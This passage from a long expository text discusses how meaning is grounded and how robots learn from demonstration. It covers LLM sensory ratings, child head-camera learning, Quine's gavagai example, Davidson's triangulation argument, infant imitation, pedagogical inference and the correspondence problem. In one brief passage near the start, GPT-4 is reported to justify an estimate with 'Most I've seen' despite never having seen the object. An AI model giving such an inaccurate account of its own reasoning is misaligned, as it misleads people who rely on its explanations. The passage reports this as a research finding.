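Blind people can also reason about colors they have never memorized. In a later study by the same group, which the National Eye Institute (2021) summarized, blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. Yet only half of the blind participants in earlier work called bananas yellow, according to Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*.

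Hauptman and colleagues then asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors various objects would have. Half the objects were ones whose makers have a reason to use many colors, such as fairy tale books, and half were ones such as instruction manuals. Both groups gave higher numbers for the first kind. A blind person's estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, and a sighted person's at 0.72. Blind people often explained their answers by the object's purpose, saying for instance that colors attract children.

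The researchers put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated with each group's at about 0.5. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. A model can learn from text both what people answer and how they justify it, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its estimates.

### Sensory judgments from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models written descriptions of pairs of sounds, colors or flavors, along with a few example ratings, and asked how similar the two were. A tone appeared as a frequency and a color as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for color, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for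 taste and 0.42 for the sound quality of musical instruments. People were not perfectly consistent about consonants either, since ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.63.

Marjieh and colleagues replaced the color codes with ordinary color names, because similar codes usually mean similar colors and the model could have relied on that. The correlation fell only to 0.79, and it was 0.77 when they showed GPT-4 pictures of the colors. For this task, at least, words were as useful as images. GPT-4 also rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. Books on music explain octaves, so the model may have learned this from people who described what they heard. That would still be learning about hearing from text, but it is not the same as being able to recognize a tone.

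Models have done worse on other tests. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some ratings measure qualities such as how exciting or pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measure how much people experience something through a sense or a movement, such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues asked four models for the same ratings, then compared how closely a model agreed with an individual person against how closely two people agreed with each other.

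| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which the model was not measurably further from a person than another person was | The same for GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Xu and colleagues also report that the two models trained with images, GPT-4 and Gemini, matched people better on dimensions related to vision. Training with images plausibly helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 had every success on sensory and motor ratings in the table and Gemini had none. GPT-4 also differed from the other models in its training text and size.

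Poor ratings may also reflect how a model uses the scale. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), the larger models broadly followed human patterns, but GPT-4 gave a large share of the words the maximum visual rating. A model that does this will rank the words poorly even if it has learned a lot about how things look.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of individual words, then compared its pattern of similarities among 1,572 English concepts with the human pattern. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, or to 0.58 when the model was trained on Dutch ratings instead. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's match with people on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. This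 suggests that the model already had some of the relevant information and learned to use it through the new training. The improvement was much smaller when the training took the form of questions and answers.

The human ratings also added information from people with bodies, so although the study is a reason not to treat a low score as the limit of what text contains, it doesn't show that the model could have reached the higher score from text alone. None of these scores sets a limit for current models, most of which train on far more images, and often on sound and video.

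### Words and pictures from one child's camera

A language model reads far more text than any child hears. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used much less data, all of it from one child, in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. A child in Australia had worn a head-mounted camera for some hours each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took about 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of this video, which is about one percent of the child's waking life.

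Their network turns an image into one vector and an utterance into another. Training makes the two vectors similar if the image and the words occurred together and dissimilar if they did not. CLIP is trained the same way, but on data from the internet instead of a child's home. The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four images from the child's recordings, only one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 62 percent of the time across 22 words, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67 percent. The network had less success with photographs of unfamiliar objects on a plain background, choosing correctly 35 percent of the time.

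So a camera, a microphone and a general learning method are enough to connect some words with how things look. But the connection depended on timing, since the score fell to 27 percent when the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the images. In a 2025 follow-up, Vong and Brenden Lake trained networks on more than 500 hours of automatically transcribed recordings from three children. Each child's recordings were enough for a network to learn which words went with which objects.

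The network had no sense of touch and made no movements of its own. It benefited from the child's movements because a child turns toward things and picks them up, which brings them to the center of the picture.

### Matching two systems without paired examples

Training on the shuffled recordings failed because the network needed to know which words went with which images. But two systems can sometimes be matched without such pairs, by comparing the patterns of similarity within each.

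Suppose that one system represents a bowl, soup and a basket. The distance between bowl and soup is 2, between bowl and basket 3, and between soup and basket 4. A second system has three unlabeled items, p, q and r, with a distance of 2 between q and r, 3 between p and r, and 4 between p and q. The bowl takes part in the two shorter distances, and so does r. So r must be the bowl, q the soup and p the basket. In general, one looks for the pairing σ that makes the following sum, over all pairs of items i and j, as small as possible:

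Σ (D₁(i, j) − D₂(σ(i), σ(j)))²

D₁ and D₂ stand for the distances in the two systems. The correct pairing gives a sum of 0. Exchanging the bowl and the soup gives 2, because two of the distances are then wrong by 1. If the basket were equally far from both, the exchange would also give 0, and we could not use the distances to tell the bowl from the soup, just as we could not use them to tell "left" from "right" on a symmetrical table.

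Trying every pairing soon becomes impractical, since ten items already allow more than 3.6 million. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found a way around this for whole vocabularies:

1. Train word vectors for English on English text and for Spanish on Spanish text, with no translations.
2. Train a mapping from English vectors to Spanish ones, together with a second network that tries to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish vectors. The mapping improves by fooling the second network.
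3. Find pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbors after the mapping, and treat them as a provisional dictionary.
4. Calculate the rotation that brings these pairs closest together, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

A rotation does not change the distances between word vectors within a language, so the method works only to the extent that the two languages' vectors are arranged the same way. For English to Spanish, the top-ranked translation was correct for about 82 percent of the test words, as good as when the method was trained with a real dictionary. For English to Chinese, it was correct for about 33 percent.

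Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found in 2018 that the method translated almost no words correctly from English to Estonian or Finnish. It also did much worse when the two collections of text covered different subjects, or when different algorithms had produced the vectors. A small hint, such as words spelled the same in both languages, made it much more reliable.

More recently, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented a method for translating between the vectors that different models assign to whole passages, using separate sets of texts for the two models. Its networks map a vector into a shared space and then into the target model's space. They are trained so that translated vectors resemble the target model's own, vectors translated there and back return nearly unchanged, and distances between vectors are preserved.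 In the best cases, the method correctly matched all of more than 8,000 shuffled vectors.

Matching pictures with words is harder. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers showed in 2025 that it can be done for many small sets of categories with the kind of sum given above. They also developed a way to choose sets that were likely to be matched successfully.

These results don't show that an isolated learner could work out what its teacher's words mean. The models all trained on things that people wrote, photographed or selected. English and Spanish writers have the same kinds of eyes and hands and write about many of the same things, so words in the two languages were related to each other in similar ways before anyone tried to match them. A machine with only sonar and wheels might group objects very differently.

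There is some direct evidence that a missing sense can prevent a match. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected judgments of how similar 93 colors look. Without using the color labels, they could align the judgments of one group of people with typical color vision with those of another such group, but not with those of color-blind people.

The engineers also had access to the inside of both systems, so they could compare thousands of vectors from each. A robot receives its owner's words and movements, but not the distances between the owner's concepts. Even a perfect match could at most let one system use the other's grounding.

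People who have just gained sight don't seem to match it with touch by structure either. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested five young people in India shortly after operations that gave them useful sight. Each felt a simple object and then had to pick it out from two. They were right 98 percent of the time by touch but only 58 percent by sight, little better than guessing. Those who were tested again improved greatly within days, during which they could see and touch the same things.

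### Relations, appearance and action

Language is a good source of knowledge about relations, and people seem to learn even some loose associations from it. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

Knowledge of appearance is patchier, and people who have it may not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them into groups. A text-only model can list such colors more reliably than many blind people, but it could not pick the yellow fruit out of a camera image because nothing has connected the word "yellow" with the camera's output. The network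 trained on the child's recordings has such a connection for a few dozen words.

The evidence on action comes almost entirely from people. *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* describes a girl who learned the layout of a new place by walking certain paths between objects, and could then go directly from one object to another by routes she had never taken. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants gestured as often as sighted ones for things that people handle, but less often for animals and things too large to handle.

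The motor ratings that Xu and colleagues collected don't support a comparable conclusion. A model could perfectly rate how much people use their hands with a flower and still be unable to pick one up. Poor ratings also don't show that a robot built on the model would fail, because the robot would train on its own movements too. To lift a full bowl of soup without spilling, the robot has to learn how its grippers respond to its commands and how the soup moves when the bowl tilts. Books and video from a child's head camera don't record what the robot's own motors do.

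## Shared attention and shared similarity in teaching

A robot's owner can also teach the word "bowl" by holding one up and saying the word. Parents often teach children this way, and it usually works. It is not obvious why, because the bowl is also white, round, a piece of crockery and one particular object with a chip in its rim, and the gesture is the same whichever of these the teacher means.

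### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits people whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit appears. The speakers always agree. But pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at attached rabbit parts and at a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so testing the word on more rabbits will not show which of these it means.

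The linguist cannot settle what "gavagai" means just by asking, because the question must also be translated. Suppose the linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A "yes" suggests that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But if the local phrase translated as "the same" means "part of the same animal as", the answer is also "yes" when "gavagai" means a rabbit part. The encyclopedia article *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that the translation of "the same" belongs to the scheme in question. Quine concluded that incompatible translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say.

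Soames points out that if Quine is right, we cannot accept even the belief that Soames's son Brian often referred to a pet rabbit called Bigwig. Rather than accept this, many philosophers would give up Quine's assumption that only behavior can settle what words mean. The problem for teaching requires only the weaker claim that a display alone fits many meanings. If teacher and pupil reliably settle on the same meaning, something besides the display must guide them both. Most likely, people notice the same things. When a rabbit runs past, both the linguist and the speaker see a whole animal, and neither thinks of rabbit stages.

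### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson found a similar ambiguity in a single creature's responses. We say that Pavlov's dog salivates at the sound of a bell, but vibrating the air near its ears or stimulating the right nerves would have the same effect, so why say that it responds to the bell? Davidson's answer involves a second creature. Applied to bowls, the argument runs:

1. What a simple thought or word is about depends at least partly on what typically causes it.
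2. Every response has many causes. Some are nearer than others (the bowl, the light it reflects, the activity in the eye), and each has many aspects, such as the bowl's color and shape.
3. Nothing in one creature's responses makes any of these the right cause, so nothing makes a response a mistake.
4. A teacher finds bowls alike, finds the pupil's utterances of "bowl" alike, and notices that the two go together. The causes of the teacher's response and of the pupil's response meet at the bowl.
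5. A teacher can therefore correct a pupil only if both react to the same distant object and find the same things alike.
6. Without such a second person, a creature has no thoughts about definite things at all.

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, describes the basic case as one in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses to it. The usual objection is that their responses share too many causes. For example, two people watching television share the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable box and every earlier cause back to the Big Bang. The nearest shared cause is the light, which is not what they are talking about. Ludwig also asks whether a second person could help if a solitary person has no definite thoughts.

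Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends the argument and thinks that many readers have deeply misunderstood it. For Davidson, what speakers mean is connected with how a competent interpreter can understand their words, and no competent interpreter would take the two people on the sofa to be discussing a cable box. This is a fair reply about people who already talk to each other, but it assumes an interpreter who has definite thoughts, so it gives little support to step 6.

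Step 5 does not depend on step 6, and it matters for robots. Suppose the owner sorts bowls by a mark on the underside that shows whether they are microwave-safe. The owner corrects the robot whenever it puts a bowl on the wrong shelf, but the robot's cameras never capture the mark. The robot is sometimes praised and sometimes corrected for bowls that look identical to it, so the corrections can't teach it anything about the mark.

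### Wittgenstein on going on in the same way

Even if a teacher and pupil attend to the same thing, they may continue from it differently. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may interpret the explanation in an unexpected way too.

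Wittgenstein concludes that people who share a language must agree in many of their judgments as well as in their definitions. Two people may define a meter identically, but if they never get the same result when they measure a table, they don't share a practice of measuring. He denies that this makes truth a matter of majority opinion, because people agree in the language they use rather than in the opinions they state in it. Two people can disagree about the table's length only because they usually agree about what a tape measure shows.

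### Where the speaker is looking

Experiments on infants show one way people narrow down what a speaker means. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, taught 48 infants between 14 and 19 months old new names for unfamiliar toys. The experimenter looked at a toy and named it, choosing the toy the infant was already looking at in one situation and a different toy in the other. Afterwards, half the infants heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half heard questions such as "Where's the one you like?", to check that infants in the first half were not just choosing a favorite.

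Infants of 14 and 15 months failed to form stable links between names and toys, even when the experimenter named the toy the infant was looking at. Only infants of 18 and 19 months found the right toy when they and the experimenter had been looking at different things. The groups were small, so the exact ages at which these abilities appear are uncertain.

Timing alone would have misled the infants in Baldwin's second situation, because they were looking at the wrong toy when the speaker said the word. The network that learned words from one child's head camera relied on what was in view when somebody spoke. To match the word to the right toy, an infant has to see the speaker's eyes, follow them to an object and take the word to be about that object. A robot whose cameras all point at the table cannot follow the speaker's gaze, because it cannot see the speaker's eyes.

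### Why the adult used her head

An observer who sees what a demonstrator is doing may still not know which parts to copy. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001) showed infants an adult who switched on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. For 13 infants, the adult had a blanket around her shoulders and her hands were free. For another 14, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket around her with both hands. A week later, the infants could play with the lamp themselves.

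About 69 percent of the infants who had seen an adult press the lamp with her head while her hands were free tried to use their own heads, compared with 21 percent of those who had seen her do it with her hands occupied. These figures are from the journal version of the study; the conference paper gives 75 and 27 percent, which do not fit the group sizes. All the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands. Gergely and colleagues argued that infants copy an odd action when it seems to be a sensible choice. On their account, using her head must have had some advantage if the adult's hands were free, but the infants had no reason to copy her if her hands were busy.

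Later studies cast doubt on this explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, replicated the difference: 71 percent of infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 29 percent when they were occupied. They suspected that the blanket distracted the infants, so they let another group get used to it for five minutes beforehand. In this group, 73 percent copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied. Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy more when the adult's posture matches their own, since infants rest their hands on the table when they lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the results of Paulus and colleagues have other explanations.

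Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 infants and found no difference between the conditions, with 46 percent copying the action in each. The adult demonstrator did not pretend to be cold, which may have removed a cue that infants need. The evidence that infants of this age reason about constraints is therefore weak.

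The reasoning is sound, whether or not infants use it. Suppose an adult with free hands would use her head 90 percent of the time if that worked better than using a hand, and 5 percent of the time if it didn't. With her hands full, she would use her head in either case. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident that the head works better should become 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 percent, confident after seeing her do it with free hands. If her hands are full, the observer should stay at 50 percent, because the action was equally likely either way. An observer who cannot see her hands and assumes they are free will reach 95 percent in both cases. A robot that watches its owner push a cupboard shut with an elbow will make this mistake if its camera shows the cupboard but not the stack of plates in the owner's hands.

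### Examples that a teacher picks on purpose

So far the demonstrator has done something while a learner watched. A teacher can also choose what to show. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching someone what "even numbers" means. The lists 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both correct, but the first might lead the pupil to think it means the number 2.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two linked equations, in which h is a hypothesis, such as a rule, and d is an example:

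P(teacher shows d, given h) ∝ P(learner believes h, given d)^α

P(learner believes h, given d) ∝ P(teacher shows d, given h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the first equation, the teacher favors examples that would lead the learner to believe the truth. The number α sets the strength of this preference. At 0 the teacher picks at random among correct examples, and at very high values the teacher always picks the best one. In the second equation, the learner weighs each hypothesis by its prior probability and by how likely a teacher would be to pick this example if the hypothesis were true. Each equation depends on the other, so one can start with a teacher who picks at random and apply the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

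Shafto and colleagues tested this with a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner guesses its edges. People who played the teacher overwhelmingly put inside points in the corners and outside points just beyond the edges. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

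Ho and colleagues extended the model to demonstrations. They asked 60 people to cross a grid to a goal and analyzed data from 58. The grid had squares of three colors, each either safe or penalized, and everyone knew which colors were safe. Some people only had to earn points, while others also knew that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid. Those who were teaching wandered through several safe colors and went back to earlier squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the rest. These detours would look like incompetence to an observer who thought the person was only trying to reach the goal. Even so, a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which makes no allowance for teaching, learned the rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the others.

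The equations also assume that teacher and learner consider the same hypotheses and initially agree on how likely each one is. This assumption is easy to meet when the concepts are rectangles, but it would fail for "gavagai" if one of the two thought in rabbit stages. Moll (2020), in *How Young Children Learn from Others*, rejects the view that a learner treats a teacher's signals as evidence. On Moll's account, teacher and child recognize each other as partners in a joint effort, and the child trusts the teacher to supply the standards for judging what they do. The equations omit this relationship, although something like it may explain how a child knows that a lesson is going on.

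### Mistaking a walk for a lesson

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use an example with two hypotheses and two demonstrations. A robot must learn whether it may walk on grass, given that it may walk on pavement. It watches a person take one of two equally good routes, over the grass or along the pavement. Suppose both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, and let α be 1.

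1. A literal walker just wants to get there. If grass is allowed, this person takes each route half the time, and if it is forbidden, always the pavement.
2. A literal learner assumes a literal walker. When it sees someone on the grass, it is certain that grass is allowed. When it sees someone on the pavement, it gives this a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3.
3. A teaching walker considers what the literal learner will conclude. If grass is allowed, the grass route would make the learner believe the truth with probability 1 and the pavement route with probability 1/3. This person therefore chooses them in the ratio 3 to 1, and takes the grass 75 percent of the time.
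4. A learner that assumes a teaching walker draws a stronger conclusion from the pavement. It gives "grass is allowed" a probability of only 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 1/5.

Further rounds of this reasoning lower the probability to 1/7, 1/9 and so on toward zero. In the end, the learner concludes that grass is forbidden just because the person stayed on the pavement. If the person was only walking home, this conclusion is far too strong.

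We can measure the cost with the penalty used earlier for poor predictions, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the truth. On average it comes to:

| | Learner assumes a literal walker | Learner assumes a teaching walker |
|---|---|---|
| The walker is literal | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The walker is teaching | 0.34 | 0.31 |

A robot that assumes the person is teaching does slightly better if they are and slightly worse if they aren't. Mistaking an ordinary walk for a lesson is worse (0.51) than mistaking a lesson for an ordinary walk (0.34). Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is never worse than the first in any task where human and robot share the same payoff, under two conditions. The first is that the learner responds as well as possible to the person it assumes, so with a literal person, one who isn't teaching, no learner can beat a literal learner,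 which assumes no teaching. The second is that a teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person would.

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. The literal learner inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the learner that assumed a teacher, even when people were trying to teach, though in that case the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that only 70 percent of the people who were supposed to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal model. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that assumed a teacher fell to 90 percent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

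A learner can still benefit from knowing how people teach. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught text-matching rules by giving strings that did or did not fit. Their examples came in clusters, and a learner that uses this structure can benefit greatly. Milli and Dragan suggest also helping the human teacher, by building robots that are easier to teach. For example, an owner who knows that the robot takes every route at face value can walk across the grass.

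## Matching bodies and controls between teacher and learner

A robot on wheels has no legs, so it cannot copy its owner's steps across the grass to a gate. It could roll along the same line or reach the gate by another route. Whether either counts as a copy depends on which of the robot's movements and positions we treat as matching the owner's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, call finding such a match the correspondence problem. As they state it, a learner observes behavior that takes a demonstrator through a series of subgoals, and must find actions for its own body that take it through corresponding subgoals.

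The problem arises even between two people. If they face each other and one raises her left arm, the other could copy her by raising his own left arm or, like a mirror image, his right. Dolphins have copied people by matching body parts much more loosely. In Louis Herman's experiments, they wiggled their pectoral fins when a person waved bent forearms, and slapped the water with their tails when a person slapped it with the legs.

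### What counts as a match

Formally, a correspondence consists of two lists of pairs. The list Φ pairs states of the learner with states of the demonstrator, where a state includes the surroundings as well as the body. The list Ψ pairs sequences of the learner's actions with sequences of the demonstrator's. Together they must satisfy one condition:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ.

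Suppose the learner, in state x, performs the action sequence s and reaches state xs, while the demonstrator, in state y, performs t and reaches yt. If x corresponds to y and s corresponds to t, then xs must correspond to yt. For example, we might list "gripper closed on the rim" and "hand around the bowl" as corresponding states, and "raise the gripper" and "lift the hand" as corresponding actions. If the bowl comes up in both cases, we can keep both lists. If it slips out of the gripper, the resulting states don't correspond and we have to change one of the lists.

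One action by the teacher may correspond to many possible actions by the learner. For example, a robot arm with more joints than a human arm can usually make the same reach in several ways. A correspondence can also be partial, covering a person's arms but not the legs.

There are usually many correspondences between two agents, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn compare attempts at copying by adding up an error over k subgoals:

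Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), for i from 1 to k.

If the measure d ignores states, only the movements matter, and the result is mimicry. If it ignores actions, the learner can use any actions that take it through the right states. If k is 1, only the end result counts. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that observers may choose different measures and so disagree about whether a copy succeeded. The definition doesn't provide a way to choose a measure, so we can calculate how good a copy is only after we have chosen one.

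### Chess pieces that copy one another

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, studied the problem in a simulation they called chessworld. Each chess piece is an agent whose body permits only certain moves. Nobody plays chess or captures anything. A Queen wanders about the board, and another piece tries to copy her from the same starting square. When the Queen moves three squares east, a simple copying rule gives these results:

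| Imitator | Its moves | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | Three squares east | On the Queen's square |
| King | One square east, three times | On the Queen's square |
| Bishop | One square northeast, one southeast | One square short |
| Knight | One hop, two squares east and one north | On a diagonally neighboring square |

The Bishop can never do better, because it always stays on squares of one color and the Queen's new square has the other.

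Suppose the Queen moves three squares east and then three north. If only her final square matters, the Bishop can copy her perfectly with one diagonal move. If the square where she turned also matters, that move misses it. If every square she crossed matters, the Bishop can visit at most three of the six. Alissandrakis and colleagues call these levels end-point, trajectory and path, and how well the Bishop imitates the Queen depends on which level is used.

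The way we measure distance can matter as much. Suppose a Rook's target is three squares east and three north, and the Rook makes only moves that bring it closer. If distance is the sum of the eastward and northward gaps, one move reduces it from 6 to 3 and another reduces it to 0. If distance is the larger of the two gaps, the Rook never moves, because it can close only one gap at a time and the other stays at 3.

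When the task involves moving objects on a table, the choice of measure starts to depend on what the demonstrator was trying to do. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, describes a system in which a person rearranges three blocks while sensors track them, and a simulated robot has to produce the same effect. Suppose the owner slides a bowl from the 10-centimeter mark to the 30-centimeter mark, next to the basket. The robot's bowl starts at 20 centimeters, and its basket is somewhere else. The robot could move its bowl the same distance (to 40 centimeters), move it to the same place (30 centimeters), or put it next to its basket.

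If both tables start out the same and the objects move in the same order, these three copies are identical, so a single demonstration can't show the robot which one the owner meant. A second demonstration with the bowl and basket in new places might, but the system did not try to work this out; the researchers chose the measure themselves.

### How ALICE builds up a correspondence

ALICE stands for Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments. It gradually builds a library that pairs the demonstrator's actions with sequences of the learner's own:

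1. When the learner observes an action for the first time, a simple procedure proposes a response. In chessworld, it repeatedly picks the move that brings the piece closest to the target and stops when no single move helps.
2. ALICE stores the action and the response as a pair.
3. When the demonstrator repeats the action, the learner uses a stored response instead of working one out again.
4. ALICE also searches the learner's past moves for runs of two to four that, taken together, had the same effect as an action already in the library, and stores these as alternatives.

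The Knight shows why the search through past moves is useful. It can copy the Queen's move of three squares east exactly by hopping one square west and two north, then two squares east and one south twice. (The paper prints a different sequence, which would end four squares too far north.) But the first hop takes the Knight further from the target, so the simple procedure never generates this sequence. The Knight may happen to make these three hops in a row while copying something else, and ALICE can then detect that together they moved it three squares east.

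The researchers gave the Knight 300 sequences of ten random Queen moves. With the simple procedure alone, it reached fewer than 20 percent of the target squares on average and did not improve. With ALICE, it became almost perfect, and the difference was statistically clear after about 75 sequences. It still failed occasionally near the edge of the board, where a stored sequence might run out of room. These failures disappeared when the researchers repeated the test in the middle of a 100-by-100 board. ALICE did not help the Bishop, because the Bishop was limited by its body rather than by its choice of moves.

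This is good evidence that a learner can find a correspondence through experience, but the task was easy in two respects. The Knight received the Queen's moves without noise and already divided into separate actions, and it knew the effect of each of its own moves. The Queen also moved at random, so her moves had no purpose for the Knight to misunderstand.

A later version controlled simulated robot arms that left a trail of paint. In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn gradually shortened the middle segment of a learner's arm while it practiced. The learner drew a smaller version of the pattern when it matched the demonstrator's changes of joint angle, but tended to keep the pattern's shape when it matched the demonstrator's poses. In another test, a two-segment arm copied a three-segment arm, and a second three-segment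 arm copied the copy. The middle arm drew a visibly different pattern, but the last arm reproduced the original perfectly.

### From the teacher to the record, and from the record to the robot

The pieces in chessworld observe each other directly. A robot's owner usually records the demonstration first, and differences can arise both in making the recording and in using it. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) therefore distinguishes two mappings. The record mapping relates what the teacher did and experienced to what the recording contains. The embodiment mapping relates the recording to what the robot can observe and do. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) explains the embodiment mapping as the question of whether the learner can carry out the recorded actions unchanged and get similar observations,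 or whether someone has to transform the actions first.

A mapping is trivial if it changes nothing. Each way of teaching makes a different part of the problem trivial:

| Way of teaching | From teacher to record | From record to robot |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Trivial | Trivial |
| Moving the robot's arm by hand | Trivial | Trivial |
| Hand-held gripper that also fits the robot | Trivial | Trivial for the gripper, not for the arm |
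| Sensors worn by the teacher | Trivial | Not trivial |
| Robot follows the teacher and records itself | Not trivial | Trivial |
| Camera watches the teacher | Not trivial | Not trivial |

"Trivial" in the middle column is a slight overstatement. During remote control, the recording contains the robot's sensor readings and the commands it received. It doesn't include what the owner may see by looking directly at the table, or what the owner may know about the guest at the door.

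Remote control is still the closest match for most tasks, because the robot produces the data and so the data fit its abilities. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) describes factories full of people who do nothing but steer robots through tasks. But every hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, and the controls are clumsy. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Chernova and Thomaz, in *Robot Learning From Human Teachers*, add that the detailed movements of a humanoid robot are hard to steer because it has many joints.

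The owner can instead move the arm through the task by hand while sensors in the joints record the motion. Roboticists call this kinesthetic teaching. The owner can demonstrate only movements that the arm can make, and learns something about its limits by moving it. But as Calinon (2019) points out, the owner doesn't perform the task personally and can control only a limited number of joints at once. According to *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), the work is also physically demanding and can damage delicate sensors.

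That survey recommends hand guiding for tasks that depend on force, since people can press with the robot as hard as the task requires. One group used it to insert capacitors into a circuit board, with a touch sensor to measure the small forces involved. However, *Multimodal and Force-Matched Imitation Learning with a See-Through Visuotactile Sensor* (2023) explains that a robot that replays only the recorded positions doesn't reproduce the forces the person applied.

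A simplified formula shows why. Many robot arms behave like a spring between their target position and their actual position:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position).

Suppose the stiffness is 500 newtons per meter and the owner wipes the table with a force of 10 newtons. To press that hard without help, the robot needs a target 2 centimeters below the surface. But the cloth never went below the surface, so the recording gives the surface as the target. The robot will follow the owner's path exactly and hardly press at all. The paper's solution is to measure the force during the demonstration and adjust the targets so that the robot recreates it. Another problem is that the person's hands may appear in the camera images. Researchers can avoid this by recording the robot again as it repeats the motion alone.

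People can demonstrate a task without a robot present if they use the same kind of device that the robot will use. In 2024, Cheng Chi and colleagues presented the Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. The robot arm carries the same kind of gripper and camera, so its images and finger movements closely match those in the demonstration. The human arm doesn't match the robot's, so the researchers had to filter out movements the robot could not make. The handle also limits what the person can feel.

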